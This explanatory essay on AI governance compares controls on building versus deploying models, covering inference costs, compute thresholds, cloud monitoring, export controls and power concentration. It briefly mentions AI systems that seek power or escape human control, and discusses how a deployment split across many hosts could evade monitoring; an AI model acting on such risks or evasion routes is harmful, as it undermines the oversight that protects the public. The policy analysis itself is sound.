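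Someone with a good home computer may be able to do a $1,000 job at home before its hosted price falls to $10. At $50 per million output tokens, the price of Fable 5, the job could use about 20 million tokens. A home GPU that wrote 50 tokens a second would need 4.6 days to produce them. At an assumed 450 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $5. If Epoch AI's one-year lag holds for this kind of job, an individual could do it at home by December 2027, nine months before the hosted price would reach $10 if it fell 13-fold a year. But Epoch AI measured that lag with benchmarks, and a small model that matches a large one on exam questions may still fail partway through a review that takes days.

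If prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate, the individual will be able to pay for today's $1,000 job by September 2028, but the large firm will then be spending its $1,000 on a better model. If the best job still costs $1,000 then, the individual will be 21.5 months behind, the same as today. If the cost of the best job instead triples every year, the individual will need almost 27 months to afford the best job available in December 2027.

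## Deciding whether controls should act on building or on deployment

If prices keep falling at Epoch AI's rate, a criminal with $10 will be able to buy today's best security review in less than two years, and could use it to find flaws to exploit. A government that wants to prevent this can try to limit who builds models capable of such reviews, or who runs them and for what. Cottier compared the barriers to building and deploying models partly to help with that choice. He advised people who work on AI governance to prioritize limiting who can develop models over limiting who can deploy them.

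### Cottier's case for acting on building

Building a GPT-3-like model took far more compute and rarer skills than using one, so few actors could do it. Cottier thought it would be easier to take advantage of that obstacle than to make deployment harder. Developers are also best placed to deploy what they build, because they have much of the necessary expertise and can reuse the chips from training. They also have the model before anyone else, so they can decide to keep it private.

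Two more of his reasons don't concern cost. Spreading the means to build models speeds up AI progress more than spreading finished models does, and he believed that faster progress raises the risk of an existential catastrophe. He also attributed much of that risk to AI systems that seek power against human wishes, rather than to people who misuse AI, and limiting who can run a model would do less about such systems.

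In February 2023 he withdrew the claim that even the largest worthwhile deployment costs about a fifth as much as development. The correction also undermined his argument about reusing chips, at least for the most popular models, because he had inferred from the same ratio that training takes much more compute than deployment. He kept his recommendation, citing the up-front cost of training in place of the ratio, and left his other reasons unchanged.

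The best remaining reason is that one company has the only copies of the model when training ends, so a government that wants to test, guard or hold back the model knows whom to ask. This is true however much the model costs to run. The argument about progress will persuade only readers who share Cottier's view of the risk, since anyone who mainly expects cures and cheaper goods from AI will see the delay as a harm.

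### Abilities that appear after training

Laws that act on building often use training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ together with a revenue test (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). The training run in the earlier worked example, at 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

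Such a threshold works only if training compute predicts what a model can do, and users can also improve results by spending more on inference. An earlier version of Ord's paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb for combining the two:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

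A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model in the worked example would need only about eight times the usual inference to perform like one at California's threshold. But Ord warns that many methods of using extra inference stop helping beyond a certain amount.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the model he took to be its starting point. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a mathematics test. Its advantage was 6 points when both models used the same number of tokens, so the other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, came from reasoning at greater length. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a graduate-level science test and 92%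 on a set of competition problems. These figures are all for one old model. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord later said he expected developers to rely on a mixture of pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference.

Tests before release can miss other gains too. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to gains from the software that users build around a model, such as tools and teams of agents, and from restricted assets such as classified data. They also describe how extra inference helps weaker models catch up, as when a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. One objection is that the most impressive demonstrations still relied on frontier or near-frontier models, so the model remains the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model still matters, but reply that more actors can reach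 a dangerous level as the models available to everyone improve.

Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a government can't use it to determine how dangerous a model will be when skilled people use it. The European rule also requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the market, so a lab could use a much more capable one internally without outsiders knowing. Ord suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

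### Whether a large deployment can hide

If good results take a lot of inference, ambitious users will need many chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) identifies an opportunity for regulators, because these users may have to rent the chips from cloud companies, which could check who their customers are. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect that control over large clusters would let governments act quickly against harmful deployments and monitor the most advanced models. Cloud companies have cut off customers before, as when Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

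Ord, by contrast, expects data-centre monitoring, customer checks and chip export controls to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI, because an operator can split inference across many sites and suppliers. Training works best with all the chips in one place.

One copy of Kimi K3 fits on a server with eight B300s, so an operator who wanted a thousand copies could in principle rent ten servers from each of a hundred hosts. Each host would see an ordinary order for 80 chips. Only someone who added up the orders across hosts would see the whole deployment of 8,000 chips.

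Customer checks are also harder to apply to inference than to training. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few large customers who book long training jobs with the enormous number of small inference requests, many of them sent by programs. It adds that rules aimed only at the biggest cloud companies would miss open-weight models running elsewhere.

Goemans and colleagues consider three kinds of cloud monitoring: checking customers' identities, scanning content for signs of misuse, and watching for unusual patterns of computation. They think a combination is most promising. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom ten are planning attacks. A content filter that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers produces about 10,000 false alarms. If 1% of honest customers also show a sudden jump in computation, and the two signals are independent, only about 100 honest customers show both signals.

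A security company that searches its clients' software for flaws may trigger both signals every day, so the signals won't be independent for that customer, and the host would have to know who it is. Customers who rent bare chips can also keep their content hidden from the host. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, so they are well placed to know the difficulties but also have an interest in stressing them.

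### Using the time before an ability spreads

Developing a model like K3 might cost about $150 million, but that doesn't deter anyone who can download the finished model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that limits on building eventually fail to prevent misuse even when nobody publishes the weights, because any given level of ability soon becomes cheap to match. A government can track the frontier by watching a few enormous projects, but a terrorist group doesn't need a frontier model, only one capable enough for a particular attack.

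Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks chip export controls are useless against someone who stacks eight GPUs in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands. Eight B300 GPUs are now enough for a copy of K3.

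She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between the first clear warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Governments and companies could help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security and build defensive tools with the best models. Against biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner also supports modest delays in releasing new abilities, and better forecasting, because both lengthen the buffer. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued for adaptation as a complement to limits on spread, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows and block useful applications along with harmful ones.

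The plan's weakness is that it leaves little time. Toner wrote that open models would catch up after months or years, but recent estimates put the lag at two to six months. That is enough time for a software company to fix a known flaw, but hardly enough for a country to build a vaccine industry. Countries therefore have to start preparing for biological threats based on forecasts, before any model has the relevant ability, or developers have to delay release for longer. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

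She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. Cottier argued for controls on building partly because of that danger, so the two disagree less than their recommendations suggest.

Pilz and colleagues want governments to require the largest developers to test for dangerous abilities and share the results, so that others know what to prepare for. These developers also have more chips than attackers, so they could run more copies of their models for defence. Some defensive uses would need new legal powers, since a system might have to enter sensitive networks or monitor private messages to detect manipulation. Where attackers have a lasting advantage, as they may in biotechnology, Pilz and colleagues want governments to be ready to restrict the dangerous ability itself.

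This combination is more convincing than either policy alone, because preparation depends on early warning and the largest developers usually have the information first.

### The concentration of power

Rules about who may build AI leave it in the hands of those who get permission. One reader of Cottier's series imagined a future in which most people write with models from two or three companies, which could make an unwelcome idea disappear from essays and news articles by training their models not to express it. Cottier acknowledged that diffusion lets less wealthy actors scrutinise the leading developers and do their own safety research.

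Licences can add to the problem. A licence that costs $5 million in tests and legal fees would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million project but 10% to that of a $50 million one. Goemans and colleagues also warn that licensing may favour incumbents.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also discusses how hard controls are to enforce. Nuclear non-proliferation has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Frontier training has a comparable bottleneck in its need for large clusters of chips, but no such bottleneck limits the spread of model weights once they are published.

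Supporters of controls can reply that power is already concentrated. Even without legal restrictions, almost no one can afford a frontier research programme. A duty to test models and report the results, applied only above a high threshold, would restrain the most powerful companies without affecting small developers.

This is a good argument for imposing duties on builders, but a poor one for limiting their number. Access through an API also doesn't fully compensate those who are excluded from building, because it can be cut off, as Anthropic's customers found in June when a government order cut off Fable 5. Anyone who wants to restrict building to a few organisations needs to explain who would restrain them.

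### What present measures affect

Several measures that governments and developers adopted or considered in recent years raise quite different barriers.

| Measure | Barrier it raises | Who can largely avoid it | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Frontier training and deployment at scale | Anyone who needs only one server | Uncertain; Chinese open models still follow within months |
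| China's draft controls on AI exports, October 2026 | Getting unpublished Chinese methods and models | Users of APIs and published weights | None known from the draft, which is not yet in force; exporters must register in advance meanwhile |
| The ban on Chinese open weights that Washington debated in summer 2026 | Lawful use by American companies | Criminals and foreign users | None, because the government decided against it |
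| Removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data | Getting one ability from a downloaded model | Anyone able to train the ability back in | A lower score on a hacking test |

The effect of chip export controls is hard to isolate. Z.ai is short of chips, as supporters of the controls would expect, but Anthropic has also run short, even though the controls don't stop it from buying chips at home. According to Kratsios, Moonshot used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, so controlling where chips go doesn't fully control who uses them. The short lag between frontier models and open-weight ones shows only that the controls haven't prevented Chinese developers from following. Without the controls, those developers might be closer to the frontier or serve many more customers.

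*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that China's draft export control list covers 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not to access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A foreign company that wanted a private copy of an unpublished Chinese model would therefore face a new barrier, while one that already has K3 would be little affected. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

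Moonshot removed hacking material while building K3.1 Pro, so its control acts on building but targets a single use. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Unlike a filter on an API, the change stays with the weights when people copy them. However, the scores don't measure how easily an attacker could train the missing skills back in, which matters more.

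### Choosing a control point

A short procedure helps match a control to a danger:

1. Name the harmful use and the actor who would attempt it.
2. Find the smallest deployment that would achieve it.
3. Ask which barrier stands highest for that actor, and whether anyone can still raise it.

If K3 is good enough to find a serious flaw in software used by hospitals, a criminal gang that wants to find one needs only a single copy of the model. Eight B300s would cost about $5,400 for a week at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. At the speed Umans AI measured, they would produce about 330 million tokens, enough for about sixteen security reviews of the size priced earlier. Needing more inference would not be a great obstacle either, because ten weeks would cost only about $54,000. Ord points out that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can spend heavily on each.

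Before Moonshot published K3, the highest barrier for the gang was the $150 million it might have cost to build such a model. Publication removed that barrier, and a cloud company is unlikely to recognise one suspicious customer with one server. The time to act was before release, when Moonshot could have tested the model, withheld it or tried to remove the ability. Now the best protection is to repair the software before the gang can attack it. If only a closed model had the ability, the gang would need an account with its host, and it would be useful for the host to monitor accounts.

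The answer is different for a security ministry that wants a model to read the private messages of 100 million people. Suppose each person's messages come to 10,000 tokens a day. In Umans AI's tests, a B300 processed about 565 prompt tokens a second while generating 69 output tokens. At that rate, the ministry would need about 20,500 chips, enough to run 2,560 copies of K3. They would cost roughly $720 million a year.

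The ministry can also download K3 for free, so stricter rules on building would come too late. Its biggest obstacle is getting enough chips. Export controls or cloud companies that refuse to serve the ministry could obstruct it, as long as other suppliers don't step in. If the ministry's own country makes the chips or already has plenty of them, only that country's laws and courts could restrain it.

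Even where chip controls work, they delay deployment only for a limited time, because the same task can come to need less hardware. For example, a smaller model might read most of the messages and pass only the suspicious ones to K3. If the hardware needed fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for prices, work that now takes 2,560 copies would need only the hardware for about 200 after one year and 15 after two. The ministry's chip orders would then be almost as hard to notice as the gang's.
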